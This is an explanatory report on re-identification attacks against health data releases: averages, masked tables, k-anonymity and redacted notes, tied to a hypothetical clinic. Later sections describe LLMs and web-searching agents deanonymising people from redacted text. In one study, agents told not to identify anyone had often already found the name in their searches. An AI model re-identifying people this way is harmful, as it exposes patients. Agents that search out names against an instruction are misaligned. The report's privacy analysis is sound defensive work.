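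In *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, Visscher and Hill (2009) calculated how many attributes an attacker needs to detect members of a group from averages of genetic data. Catching 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders takes about six independent attributes for every person in the group. Catching 99% while wrongly flagging one outsider in a million takes about 50 per person.

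The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent, that the published averages are exact, and that the attacker knows both the population averages and Ruth's own values. An attacker can often succeed without all of these conditions. For example, one who has to estimate the population averages from a reference sample the same size as the published group can still run the test but needs twice as many attributes, according to Visscher and Hill. Without either the population averages or a reference sample, the test has little power.

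### Pooled DNA

The attack became widely known through forensic science. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether one person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. They used markers, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each marker, they checked whether the person's DNA was closer to the mixture's average or to a reference population's, then combined the results.

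They made eight kinds of mixture, containing DNA from two to more than 200 people. In all the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every member with no false positives, even where each person had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. The test separated members from outsiders just as well with 50,000 markers as with 504,605. In the two-person mixtures, it also flagged relatives of the people present, so an attacker without Ruth's DNA might be able to use her mother's instead.

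Medical researchers had been publishing marker averages for groups of patients, partly to conceal individual patients. In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, restricted access to such averages because of Homer's result.

Later work found that Homer's original test was badly calibrated. Visscher and Hill simulated a published group of 1,000 and a reference sample of 100, and Homer's test wrongly identified 99.4% of people in neither group as members of the published one. The smaller sample's averages are noisier, so almost anyone looks closer to the larger group. Visscher and Hill's own test wrongly flagged 6.5%. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) also found it difficult to set accurate thresholds, because results for people outside the data are sensitive to the assumptions.

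Large groups weaken even a well-calibrated test. With 50,000 markers and a published group of 10,000, Visscher and Hill's test caught 71% of members if the attacker knew the population averages exactly, but only 19% if the attacker estimated them from 1,000 people. Measuring more markers doesn't help the attacker much, because people inherit neighbouring markers together and the whole genome contains only about 50,000 independent ones. With that many markers and a study of 500,000 people, √(d/n) would be about 0.3. Bacanu (2017) argues in *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies is unlikely to threaten subject privacy* that the danger was established for small, homogeneous studies. The arithmetic supports his conclusion for very large studies, but not for a clinic with 100 patients.

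### Noisy averages

Dwork, Smith and colleagues found in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that rounding the averages or adding noise protects against this test less than one would expect. Their attacker has the target's data, the noisy averages, and the data of one random person from the same population. The attacker measures how closely each person matches the averages, and concludes that the target's data was used to compute them if the target matches much better than the random person.

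If the target isn't in the data, the two people are interchangeable, so the attacker rarely mistakes an outsider for a member, however the publisher made the averages. Noise can therefore only make the attacker miss members, and it can't hide all of them if the averages stay roughly right. For example, if 100 people all have the value +1, the published average has to be above, say, +0.5. If their values then change to −1 one at a time, the published average has to end up below −0.5, so each change moves it by more than 0.01 on average.

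An attacker with so little information needs the number of attributes to grow with n² instead of n, which for 100 people means something like 10,000. The attacker is also only guaranteed to detect one member, because the publisher might have computed the averages from a few randomly chosen records, and nobody could detect the people left out. However, if the noisy figures depend only on the true averages, as they do with ordinary rounding, the attacker can detect every member. More accurate averages and more reference people bring the number of attributes needed back towards n.

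*Robust Traceability of Trace Amounts* (2015) also simulated a group of 100 people whose published averages were rounded to multiples of 0.1. With 5,000 attributes, the test gave a reliable signal of whether a person was in the data once the attacker had about 25 reference people. Rounding gave little protection because it typically changes an average by about 0.03, less than the chance variation in a group of 100. These simulations used independent attributes, which real records rarely have.

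### Attributes that go together

If Ruth is diabetic, she probably also has high blood sugar and takes medicine to lower it. The simple test counts these as three pieces of evidence, although they are closer to one. If the patients happen to include unusually many diabetics, that could then outweigh all the other evidence.

Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, using simulated populations in which half the attributes were copies of one another. The standard tests performed poorly. They improved a lot when the attacker ignored the copies, but an attacker who guessed wrongly which half to ignore did worse than a coin flip.

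To avoid guessing, Oakley and colleagues gave the attacker a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with the probabilities attached. The attacker uses it to calculate how likely the target is to be in the data, given the averages. This attack beat the standard tests on five commonly used example networks, whose dependencies are too complicated to correct by hand.

An attacker could learn such a network from data about similar people. Oakley and colleagues mention a 2025 breach at Columbia University that exposed the records of more than 870,000 applicants. Someone with those records could learn how applicants' attributes are correlated, then attack the admissions statistics of other Ivy League universities. Correlation reduces the effective number of attributes, but a publisher shouldn't rely on it to confuse the attacker.

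### Location totals

Results from real location data are less clear-cut. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) used a month of journeys by 10,000 frequent users of London's Oyster travel cards and three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis. The published aggregates were hourly counts of people at each station or taxis in each grid square. For each of 150 targets per city, they trained a classifier to tell from a group's counts whether the target was in the group.

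The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random group containing the target above a random group that doesn't (the AUC), so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives average London scores for the better classifiers.

| What the attacker has | Groups of 50 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That week's journeys for 1,100 people, including the target | 0.94 | 0.83 | nearer 0.5 |
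| Earlier totals for different groups, and whether the target was in each | 0.89 | 0.78 | about 0.5 |
| Earlier totals for the same groups, and whether the target was in each | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | 0.99 |

In the last row, one classifier still scored 0.99 with groups of 9,500, but this attacker already knew whether the target had been in each of those groups, so recognising a group's travel pattern a week later would be enough. The other rows are better evidence of what totals reveal about one person, and there the attack largely stopped working at 1,000 people. These results may still understate the danger, because Pyrgelis and colleagues reduced each station's week of counts to seven summary numbers.

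Releases covering shorter periods were safer. For the same groups of 1,000 commuters, the score was 0.97 with a full Monday's counts and 0.91 with eight hours of a Monday. People travel less predictably on Saturdays, and the score fell to 0.80 for a full Saturday and 0.72 for eight hours of one. Taxis, which follow no routine, were harder to detect than commuters.

Pyrgelis and colleagues also tested noise that satisfied differential privacy against an attacker with perfect prior knowledge. With a method designed for time series and ε = 1, the noise removed about 90% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, but the London counts were off by about 70% on average. At ε = 10 the counts were off by 3%, but an attacker who had trained on similarly noisy counts lost only a fifth of the advantage.

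A later attack, described in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024), needs no data on other people. The attacker instead generates realistic journeys from the published totals. The attack still worked when the attacker knew only 10% of the target's movements.

### How many figures a group can carry

An attacker can't run the test without knowing Ruth's values. Her neighbours know that she smokes and keeps bees, but they don't know 1,000 of her test results. A laboratory, an insurer or another hospital might know them.

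The attacker also needs some reason to suspect that Ruth is a patient. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an attack threatens privacy only if it significantly shifts what the attacker already believed. If someone ran the test on all 100,000 adults in the region, with the threshold at 3.2 standard deviations, they would flag about 50 of the 100 HIV patients and about 80 people who aren't patients, so most of the people flagged wouldn't be patients. But if the attacker already thought there was a one in ten chance that Ruth was a patient, a flag would raise that to about 99%.

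The clinic can control the number of independent figures it sends (d) and the size of the group (n), but not what an attacker knows or suspects. Doubling d helps the attacker exactly as much as halving n, and a minimum group size limits only n. The clinic's 24 shares of missed appointments for 4,000 patients give a signal of about 0.08 standard deviations, which is negligible. If it sent 25 averages instead of 1,000 for the 100 HIV patients, the signal would be 0.5. A test that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders would then catch only about 13% of the patients.

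Genetic researchers already apply this rule. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, which used DNA from Ancestry customers, reports statistics for only a subset of markers, citing the √(d/n) relationship.

The formula describes a typical member, and unusual people are easier to detect. By the same arithmetic, having one attribute that only 1% of the population shares adds about as much signal as having a hundred ordinary attributes, so the clinic should leave rare conditions out of the table or merge them into broader categories. It should also keep a total count of the figures it sends about the same patients. Eighty new averages a month come to 960 in a year, though figures that barely change from month to month add less signal than new ones.

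## How masked records are matched to named people

The tests on averages work only if the attacker already has a great many of Ruth's values. Masked records are easier to attack because each row still holds one patient's data, so an attacker who links any part of a row to a name learns the rest of it. A linkage attack can do this with an electoral roll, for example, but only if few people share the same sex, birth date and postcode.

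### A town of 40,000

Suppose the clinic's 4,000 patients all live in a town of 40,000 people, who span 80 birth years and 20 postcode areas. Sex, birth year and postcode area can combine in 2 × 80 × 20 = 3,200 ways. If people were spread evenly across these combinations, a row with only those three facts would match about 12 residents.

Using the full birth date multiplies the combinations by 365, to 1,168,000, or about 29 per resident. The chance that none of the other 39,999 people shares a given resident's combination is then (1 − 1/1,168,000)^39,999, or about 97%.

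Cutting birth dates down to the year protects Ruth much less from a neighbour who has seen her in the waiting room than from a stranger with the electoral roll. The neighbour knows she is a patient, so they only have to tell her apart from the other 3,999 patients. There are 3,200 combinations of sex, birth year and postcode area, which is an average of 1.25 patients per combination. About 29% of patients would be the only one with their combination.

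Populations are spread unevenly, and people are harder to single out where many others share their sex, birth year and postcode. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) gives a formula for this effect. If n people share all three details, and births fall evenly through the year, the share of them with a unique birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). That is 97% for a dozen people, as in the town, but only 25% for 500 women aged 19 in a student district. Golle found that Americans of about 20 were the hardest to single out, because so many of them live in college towns, and that the risk rose rapidly after 50. He advised much greater care with the medical data of elderly people, which would include Ruth's.

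The best-known estimate for a whole country comes from Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, which used the 1990 census to calculate that 87% of Americans were probably unique by sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). Golle repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the difference from Sweeney's figure for certain, but suspected that the 1990 ZIP code figures were too coarse, since they came from a sample and gave ages in five-year bands. His figure is safer to quote because he set out his method in full. He also found that giving only the month and year of birth cut the unique share from 63% to 4.2%, and giving only the year cut it to 0.2%.

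### The governor's hospital record

Sweeney became interested in these numbers through a match she had made in the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts had released hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and family members, without names but with ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. She reports in *k-anonymity* (2002) that six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his ZIP code.

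Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, pointed out that the voter list used to identify Weld held 54,805 people in a city of about 99,000. It left out roughly 35% of adults, and one of them might have shared Weld's sex, ZIP code and date of birth. He used census counts of 50-year-old men in the ZIP code to estimate a 62% to 66% chance that nobody else did. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated 58%. They added that if one other man did share all three details, the match would still be right half the time, which raised the chance of a correct match to 77%.

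Both calculations probably understate the chance that Sweeney had the right man. They count every man of Weld's age in the ZIP code as someone who might have shared his birthday, although she could already rule out the registered ones using the voter list. If 35% of about 174 men were missing from the list, about 60 could have shared his birthday, and the chance that none did is about 85%.

Barth-Jones's other objection is stronger. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the diagnosis and his discharge the next day. Anyone who had those reports could have found his record without a voter list. The case is therefore weaker evidence about voter lists, but good evidence that a hospital date can identify someone. Sweeney also knew from the coverage that Weld was in the data, which an attacker wouldn't usually know about a person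 picked at random.

Sweeney later tested the method on people whose names could be checked. Of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013). Her team named 241 of them, or 42%, from voter rolls and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. In that test, gaps in the public lists mostly caused her team to miss people and rarely to name the wrong person.

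### Films, journeys and visits

The clinic can coarsen sex, age and postcode because there are only three of them. Coarsening is much harder with long lists, such as everything a person has bought or every appointment they have had. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed why, using film ratings that Netflix had published for a competition. The file held about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed.

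Their attacker knows a few films that the target has seen, with rough ratings and dates, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each row in the file, the attacker checks which of the known films appear there with a similar rating and date.
2. Each film that agrees adds to the row's score, and rare films add more. The weight is 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
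3. The attacker compares the best score with the second best, and accepts the match only if the gap is more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

The third step guards against false matches. Netflix had published the ratings of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the best-scoring row might belong to someone who merely resembled the target. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this step by deleting the target's row and running the attack again. With high probability, the attack correctly found no match.

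The attack singled out 99% of subscribers using eight films, of which two could be wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks. Two films with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, knowing six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular was enough for 84%. Most subscribers' lists don't resemble anyone else's, so an attacker can get several details wrong and the rest will still match the right row better than any other.

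These percentages assume the attacker has the information. To test whether real attackers could get it, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the file with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. They found two matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was at most two. They couldn't confirm either match, but gaps that large are unlikely to be chance. One of the matched rows suggested the person's politics and religious views, which his public ratings had not revealed.

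Phone location records can also single people out. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of location data for 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. The study measured how distinctive people's movements are and didn't identify anyone by name. To do that, an attacker would have to learn from another source where the target was at four different times, though a colleague or an ex-partner could easily know that much.

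The visit dates in the clinic's masked file have the same weakness. Suppose a neighbour has driven Ruth to three appointments and remembers the dates. If patients come about six times a year, spread over 250 working days, another patient has a 2.4% chance of an appointment on any one of the three dates and about a 1 in 72,000 chance of appointments on all three. Among 4,000 patients, Ruth's row would be the only match about 95% of the time, even if the clinic had deleted her sex, age and postcode. Sending the number of missed visits, or the gaps between visits, instead of the dates would remove most of this risk and might work nearly as well.

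Sensor readings can identify people too, though less well with fewer supporting details. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, a program matched 94.9% of the adults in one US health survey from their recorded activity and demographic details. When the only demographic details were age and sex, it matched 32%.

### Does releasing a sample help?

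Organisations often release only part of their data and argue that any match might belong to somebody who was left out. Rocher and colleagues estimated how much protection partial release gives, using the same formula as the town calculation, (1 − p)^(n−1), where n is the size of the population and p is the chance that a random person has exactly the target's combination of values. In the town, p was the same for everybody, but Rocher and colleagues estimated it separately for each person by learning from the sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated.

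They tested the method on 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could check its estimates. With a 1% sample, when the model estimated that a person had more than a 95% chance of being unique in the whole population, it was wrong about one time in fifteen on average. They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. For Weld, adding his number of children (five) to the three original details would have raised the chance of a correct match from 77% to 99.8%.

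The main objection to estimates of this kind is that a record can be unique without being linked to a name. Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that researchers who calculate uniqueness skip the hardest step, which is building a complete and accurate register of the population, with names, to match against. An attacker would need a source that held all 15 attributes and recorded them in the same way. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* therefore estimates the chance that someone who picks a row and tries to match it to a real person will succeed, which is closer to a real attack.

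The objection seems right about the 99.98% figure, which few attackers could exploit, but it is a weaker argument for sampling as a defence. An employer or insurer may already know a dozen facts about one person and need no register. Rocher and colleagues' results suggest that such an employer or insurer could often be confident of a match in a 1% sample.

### k-anonymity

In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which puts rows into matching groups of at least k, as a defence against linkage. This table shows the values the clinic holds for five of its patients and the coarser values it sends.

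| Sex | Birth date held | Birth years sent | Postcode held | Postcodes sent | Diagnosis sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (Ruth) | 3 May 1952 | 1950–59 | 4101 | 4100–4109 | Emphysema |
| Woman | 19 Nov 1957 | 1950–59 | 4106 | 4100–4109 | Emphysema |
| Man | 8 Feb 1981 | 1980–89 | 4112 | 4110–4119 | Asthma |
| Man | 27 Jul 1984 | 1980–89 | 4115 | 4110–4119 | Diabetes |
| Man | 2 Sep 1988 | 1980–89 | 4118 | 4110–4119 | Gout |

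The smaller group has two rows, so k = 2. As in the earlier example with k = 4, everyone in Ruth's group has emphysema, so an attacker can learn her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) describes later rules meant to close this gap. One, *l-diversity*, requires each group to contain varied sensitive values. Another, *t-closeness*, requires each group's mix of those values to be similar to the whole table's.

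The three men have different diagnoses, so the file protects them better, but only until the clinic sends another one. Suppose that next year's file uses different age bands, and the man born in 1984 falls into a group whose diagnoses are diabetes, depression and emphysema. Even if each file is k-anonymous on its own, someone who knows that he is in both, and that his diagnosis hasn't changed, can tell that he has diabetes, the only diagnosis found in both groups. If the clinic also used the same pseudonyms in both files, an attacker could join the rows on the pseudonym.

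*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows that an attacker can sometimes reverse the coarsening itself. Its smallest example has four people and two yes-or-no columns, old and rich. One person is both, one is old but not rich, and two are neither. To make every row match at least one other (k = 2), a program can leave the last two rows alone and blank out "rich" for the two old people. A reader who knows that the program never hides more than it must can infer what the blanks contain. If the two hidden entries had been the same, the rows would already have matched and the program would have hidden nothing, so one of the old people must be rich and the other not.

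Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this reasoning undoes much of the protection provided by any program that coarsens values in fixed steps and never more than necessary. In one construction, with naturally clustered data, the attacker narrows at least three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the rows. In a more contrived one, the attacker very probably recovers every value. Both attacks work even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier, a practice nobody had previously shown to be unsafe. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because Cohen didn't test them on real software and, as far as he knew, none of the free packages he listed guarantees that it coarsens no more than necessary.

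His third attack used a real file. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online courses, with k = 5, after following government guidance and consulting privacy experts. They had applied the rule separately to 17 sets of columns, such as a student's sex, birth year, country and forum posts in one course. When Cohen put all the columns together, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique, the same failure as with the clinic's two files but within a single release. Some had left details such as sex or birth year blank, and allowing for that reduced the number to 9,125 (1.9%).

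Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting tools and used them to search for 135 of the most exposed students, going by the course certificates listed on profiles. He matched three, and learned from the file that each had also failed to finish a course. His ethics board didn't allow him to contact them, so he could only estimate that the matches were 90% to 95% likely to be right.

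### How often real attacks succeed

Three out of 135 is a low rate for a file that Cohen chose because it was vulnerable. Surveys of published attacks raise similar doubts about how easy linkage is in practice. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 attacks that had re-identified people. On average, the attackers succeeded with 26% of records, and with 34% in the attacks on health data (95% confidence interval 0 to 74%). Success rates ranged from 18 out of 20 people in a cancer registry to one person out of 135,000 in the Weld case.

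Only two of the 14 attacks involved data that the publisher had de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those involved health data. In that test, which the US health department commissioned, a team used commercial data it had bought to try to identify the patients in about 15,000 hospital records of Hispanic patients. The hospital system had masked the records under *Safe Harbor*, a checklist in US health-privacy rules that requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more precise than a year. The hospital system checked the team's matches and found that two were right, a rate of 0.013%. Barth-Jones reports that the risk was below 0.22% even under the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know.

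Safe Harbor would also have made Weld harder to find. Barth-Jones calculates that about 7,300 men in his three-digit ZIP area would have shared his birth year, and his record would not have included his admission date.

These results are encouraging about strangers who match demographic details in bulk, but less relevant to a neighbour or relative who knows about one person's illness. They also rest on very little evidence, which El Emam and colleagues concluded was insufficient to show whether de-identification works. They noted that successful attacks may go unreported because they embarrass someone, and failed ones because they are dull. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed in *Correction* (2015) that all four authors consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded a company, Privacy Analytics. That is a reason to read them carefully, though their conclusion doesn't particularly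 favour their business.

Rocher and colleagues list several later cases, including medical records covering a tenth of Australia's population, which researchers re-identified six weeks after the government released them in 2016. Golob and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knew a few of a person's details and tried to infer the rest. These attacks worked better on de-identified tables than on synthetic ones. Two common kinds of masking, blanking out cells and swapping values between similar records, left many real values in place. Which details the attacker knew mattered more than how many.

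An attacker's access to matching side information depends partly on where the file is kept. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published method for re-identifying people when researchers work inside a secure environment that keeps other datasets out. An organisation that sends masked rows to an external model gives up that control. Its contract can forbid the provider from matching the rows with other data, but an intruder who copies the provider's logs can compare them with any list they can obtain.

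## What redacted text and disguised numbers still reveal

The clinic can coarsen a birth date or a postcode because each has its own column. Doctors' notes have no columns, and a patient may have mentioned anything. Suppose one of Ruth Odell's notes reads:

> Mrs Odell, 74, retired postmistress, came with her son Martin. Emphysema, still smoking. Keeps bees behind the old station. Fell off a ladder in May while painting the chapel. Missed her June review because the 14 bus no longer stops near her.

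A good redaction tool would remove "Odell" and "Martin", and perhaps "May" and "June". Many people in the town would still know who the patient is.

### How redaction tools work

Rule-based redaction tools look for patterns, such as the format of a patient number or a capitalised word after "Mrs", and check words against lists of names. Neural taggers learn to label names, places and dates from text in which people have marked them. Large language models can redact text by following a written instruction. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) compares all three approaches on Dutch-language clinical text. Its large language model ran on a local computer, so the notes did not have to go to an outside service. A clinic that used an external model for redaction would have to send it the names.

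When the tool finds a name, it can black out the name, replace it with a placeholder such as [PERSON], or insert a realistic false name, called a *surrogate*. It can also shift dates or make them less exact. A tool's *sensitivity* is the share of identifying words it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of other words it leaves alone.

Even a tool with perfect scores would leave most of Ruth's note in place, because her job, her illness, the places she goes and the order of events are not names. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane", and probably few people fit all four.

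### How much meaning survives

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much of a record an attacker could recover after redaction. Their attacker holds the redacted dataset and knows three facts about one person. The test works as follows:

1. An LLM splits each original record into single claims, such as "the patient smokes".
2. The attacker receives three of these claims, picked at random and reworded, since a neighbour wouldn't know the doctor's exact words.
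3. A search program compares the meaning of each claim with the redacted records, and the attacker picks the record that matches most often.
4. An LLM checks every claim in the original record against the one the attacker picked, and scores how much of it is still there.

One test used MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions. After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool removed personal information, 74% of the information was still there. The tool took out direct identifiers but left the history of the illness, the patient's social life and the test results.

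The 74% is the share of medical content that survives redaction, not the share of patients an attacker could name. Unredacted records scored 85% on the same measure, so the tool lowered the score by only 11 points, and the attack wouldn't have recovered everything even without it. Exam questions usually describe a patient without a name, which leaves a tool that looks for names little to remove. A better measure of identification is how often the attacker picked the right record, which was 92% without redaction and 79% after the Azure tool.

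Xin and colleagues also tested a method in which an LLM guesses personal attributes such as age, job and income from the text, rewrites the text to block the guesses, and repeats this three times. The rewritten text kept 47% of the information, and the attacker still found the right record 54% of the time. The method covers only a fixed list of eight attributes, which does not include beekeeping.

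### Filling in the blanks

An attacker can also try to guess the redacted words. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, did this with 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked everything that might identify someone. Their program searches a collection of background documents for passages that seem relevant to a blank, and a small LLM uses them to guess the missing words. The program writes each guess into the judgment before moving on to the next blank, so a correct guess can help with later ones. It goes through the blanks in several orders and combines the guesses by a weighted vote.

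With general background material, such as court summaries and legal reports, the program filled in about 15% of all the blanks exactly, but only about 7% of the direct identifiers. When the background material included the original judgments, it filled in 57% of all the blanks and 82% of the direct identifiers.

The higher figures, for someone who already has the originals, matter when the redacted copy comes with new information. If the clinic sends redacted notes to an external model and the log also holds the model's assessment of each patient, a former employee with the old notes could match those assessments to names.

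That employee might not need an LLM. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, point out that someone can search the original collection for a phrase from the redacted text. Searching for "keeps bees behind the old station" would probably find Ruth's note at once. Lison and Anderson's defence resembles k-anonymity, applied to phrases instead of columns. It indexes every short run of words, finds those that occur in fewer than k documents, alone or in combination, and has an LLM reword them until the search no longer works. In tests on court cases and Wikipedia biographies, this stopped the searches and kept the text close to its original meaning. It does not stop someone who searches by meaning, because the reworded note would still mention beekeeping.

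### Finding a name among thousands

The attackers described so far already know the person or hold a related document. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a program can find the right person in a large crowd from free text alone. The Netflix attack could rely on every row listing films, ratings and dates in the same format. Forum posts and doctors' notes have no common format, so matching them used to require slow work by a human investigator.

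Their main test used 987 people with both a profile on the careers site LinkedIn and an account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and then tried to find each LinkedIn user's account among about 89,000:

1. **Extract.** An LLM reads everything a forum user has written and summarises it as a short biography. Another summary covers the LinkedIn profile.
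2. **Search.** A program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 forum users whose numbers are closest to those of the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Verify.** A cheap LLM picks the best of the 100 or declines to choose. A stronger one then compares that candidate with the profile in detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger LLM gives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen threshold.

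*Precision* is the share of the attacker's matches that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all the people that the attacker correctly identifies. With the threshold set for 90% precision, the LLM method had a recall of 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among all 89,000. An adapted version of the Netflix attack, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, had a recall of 0.1%. At 99% precision, the LLM method's recall was still 45%.

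These people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who are. The amount of text also matters. In another test, they matched users across film forums on Reddit. At 90% precision, they found 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Ten years of clinic notes under one pseudonym are closer to the ten-film case, and a single note is closer to the one-film case.

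Lermen and colleagues also gave the task to an *agent*, an LLM that can run web searches and decide what to look for next. Working from summaries of Hacker News users without names or handles, it correctly identified 226 out of 338 people and gave 25 wrong answers. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so someone who had stolen notes on all 4,000 of the clinic's patients could try to identify every one for $4,000 to $16,000. The attempts would mostly fail for patients with no information about them online, but Ruth's beekeeping may well be mentioned in a local newsletter.

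### Agents against redacted interviews

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how well masking protects people from AI agents that search the web. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. An LLM used those pages to write a fictional interview with each person that described their work without naming them. The researchers then removed any remaining personal names and hid the forum from the agents' search results. The five best agents named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews.

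The comparison of defences used 143 interviews in which at least one agent had already identified the subject. The table shows the share of these subjects that twelve set-ups identified on average, and the share that the best set-up identified.

| Defence | Average | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | 75% | 97% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool | 62% | 85% |
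| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 46% | 66% |
| Deleting the passages that a specially trained model marks as risky | 35% | 56% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34% | 57% |
| Telling the agent not to identify anyone | 22% | 58% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a mention of someone's role alongside a project and a number of years, which contain few names to mask. False details worked better, but several agents noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors, and still identified the right person.

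The instruction in the last row can't protect anyone from an attacker, who would leave it out. It could help keep the external model from putting a name in its answer. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it, so the name would be in the agent's search records. Turning off web search doesn't solve the problem either, because three models that anyone can download and run identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training.

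The percentages in the table apply only to people an agent could already find, all of whom had described themselves publicly. When Wen and Li ran a similar attack on 1,250 real interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic had published, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. Most patients are probably more like the 1,250 than the 822. Still, 3.4% is a lot for medical records, and it's hard to tell in advance which patients would be identified.

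### Evidence that redaction works

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) got a much more reassuring result in *The Text Beside the Image*. They ran 13 detectors, including rules, neural taggers and LLMs, and replaced everything that any of them flagged. In 400 German hospital discharge letters about 270 patients, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. In a newsletter post about the preprint, Maier (2026) wrote that with enough detectors, "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe."

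How far that goes depends on the attacker, and the preprint tests three:

- One attacker counts how often each surrogate name appears and compares the counts with a public list of how common real names are. If the most frequent surrogate stood for the most frequent real name, the counts would give it away. This recovered nobody.
- Another compares the words around a surrogate in one document with the words around known people in others. On the discharge letters it found nobody, and a version with training found about one person in 138 attempts, which is no better than guessing.
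- The last is an LLM that sees one masked mention and ten candidate names. On the discharge letters it picked the right name 8.5% of the time with surrogates and 12% with placeholders, where chance is 10%.

None of these attackers searches the web or knows anything about the patient's life. The letters are also an easy case, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier team had already de-identified them, so the researchers inserted invented names to have something to find. Comparing the surrounding words identified under 3% of people even before the redaction, partly because more than half of them appear in only one letter and discharge letters sound much alike. They therefore attribute their near-zero figures more to the letters than to the protection. The researchers also left the dates in, which can be enough to identify someone, as with the neighbour who drove Ruth to three appointments.

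The results on e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron are better evidence, because real people recur in them under their real names. An attack that compared the surrounding words identified the right person in 72% of attempts on the original e-mails and 0.9% after redaction. With training, it succeeded in 3.9% of attempts on the redacted e-mails. Redaction helped a lot, but the trained attack still did about 146 times better than chance.

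The preprint also makes a convincing case for using many detectors at once. When the researchers replaced a word only if at least two detectors agreed on it, the names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack on surrounding words worked five times as often. However, replacing every word that any detector flags also removes ordinary words, about 13% of them in the discharge letters and 38% in the e-mails.

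The results of Maier and colleagues don't conflict with those of Wen and Li. Maier and colleagues show that software can now find nearly every name, at least in German letters and English e-mails, though it did worse on Chinese and Arabic. Wen and Li's interviews contained no personal names to begin with, so better name detection would hardly have helped. For the clinic, a large set of detectors would protect the records from a reviewer who happens to open the file and doesn't know the town, but would do much less against one who knows it.

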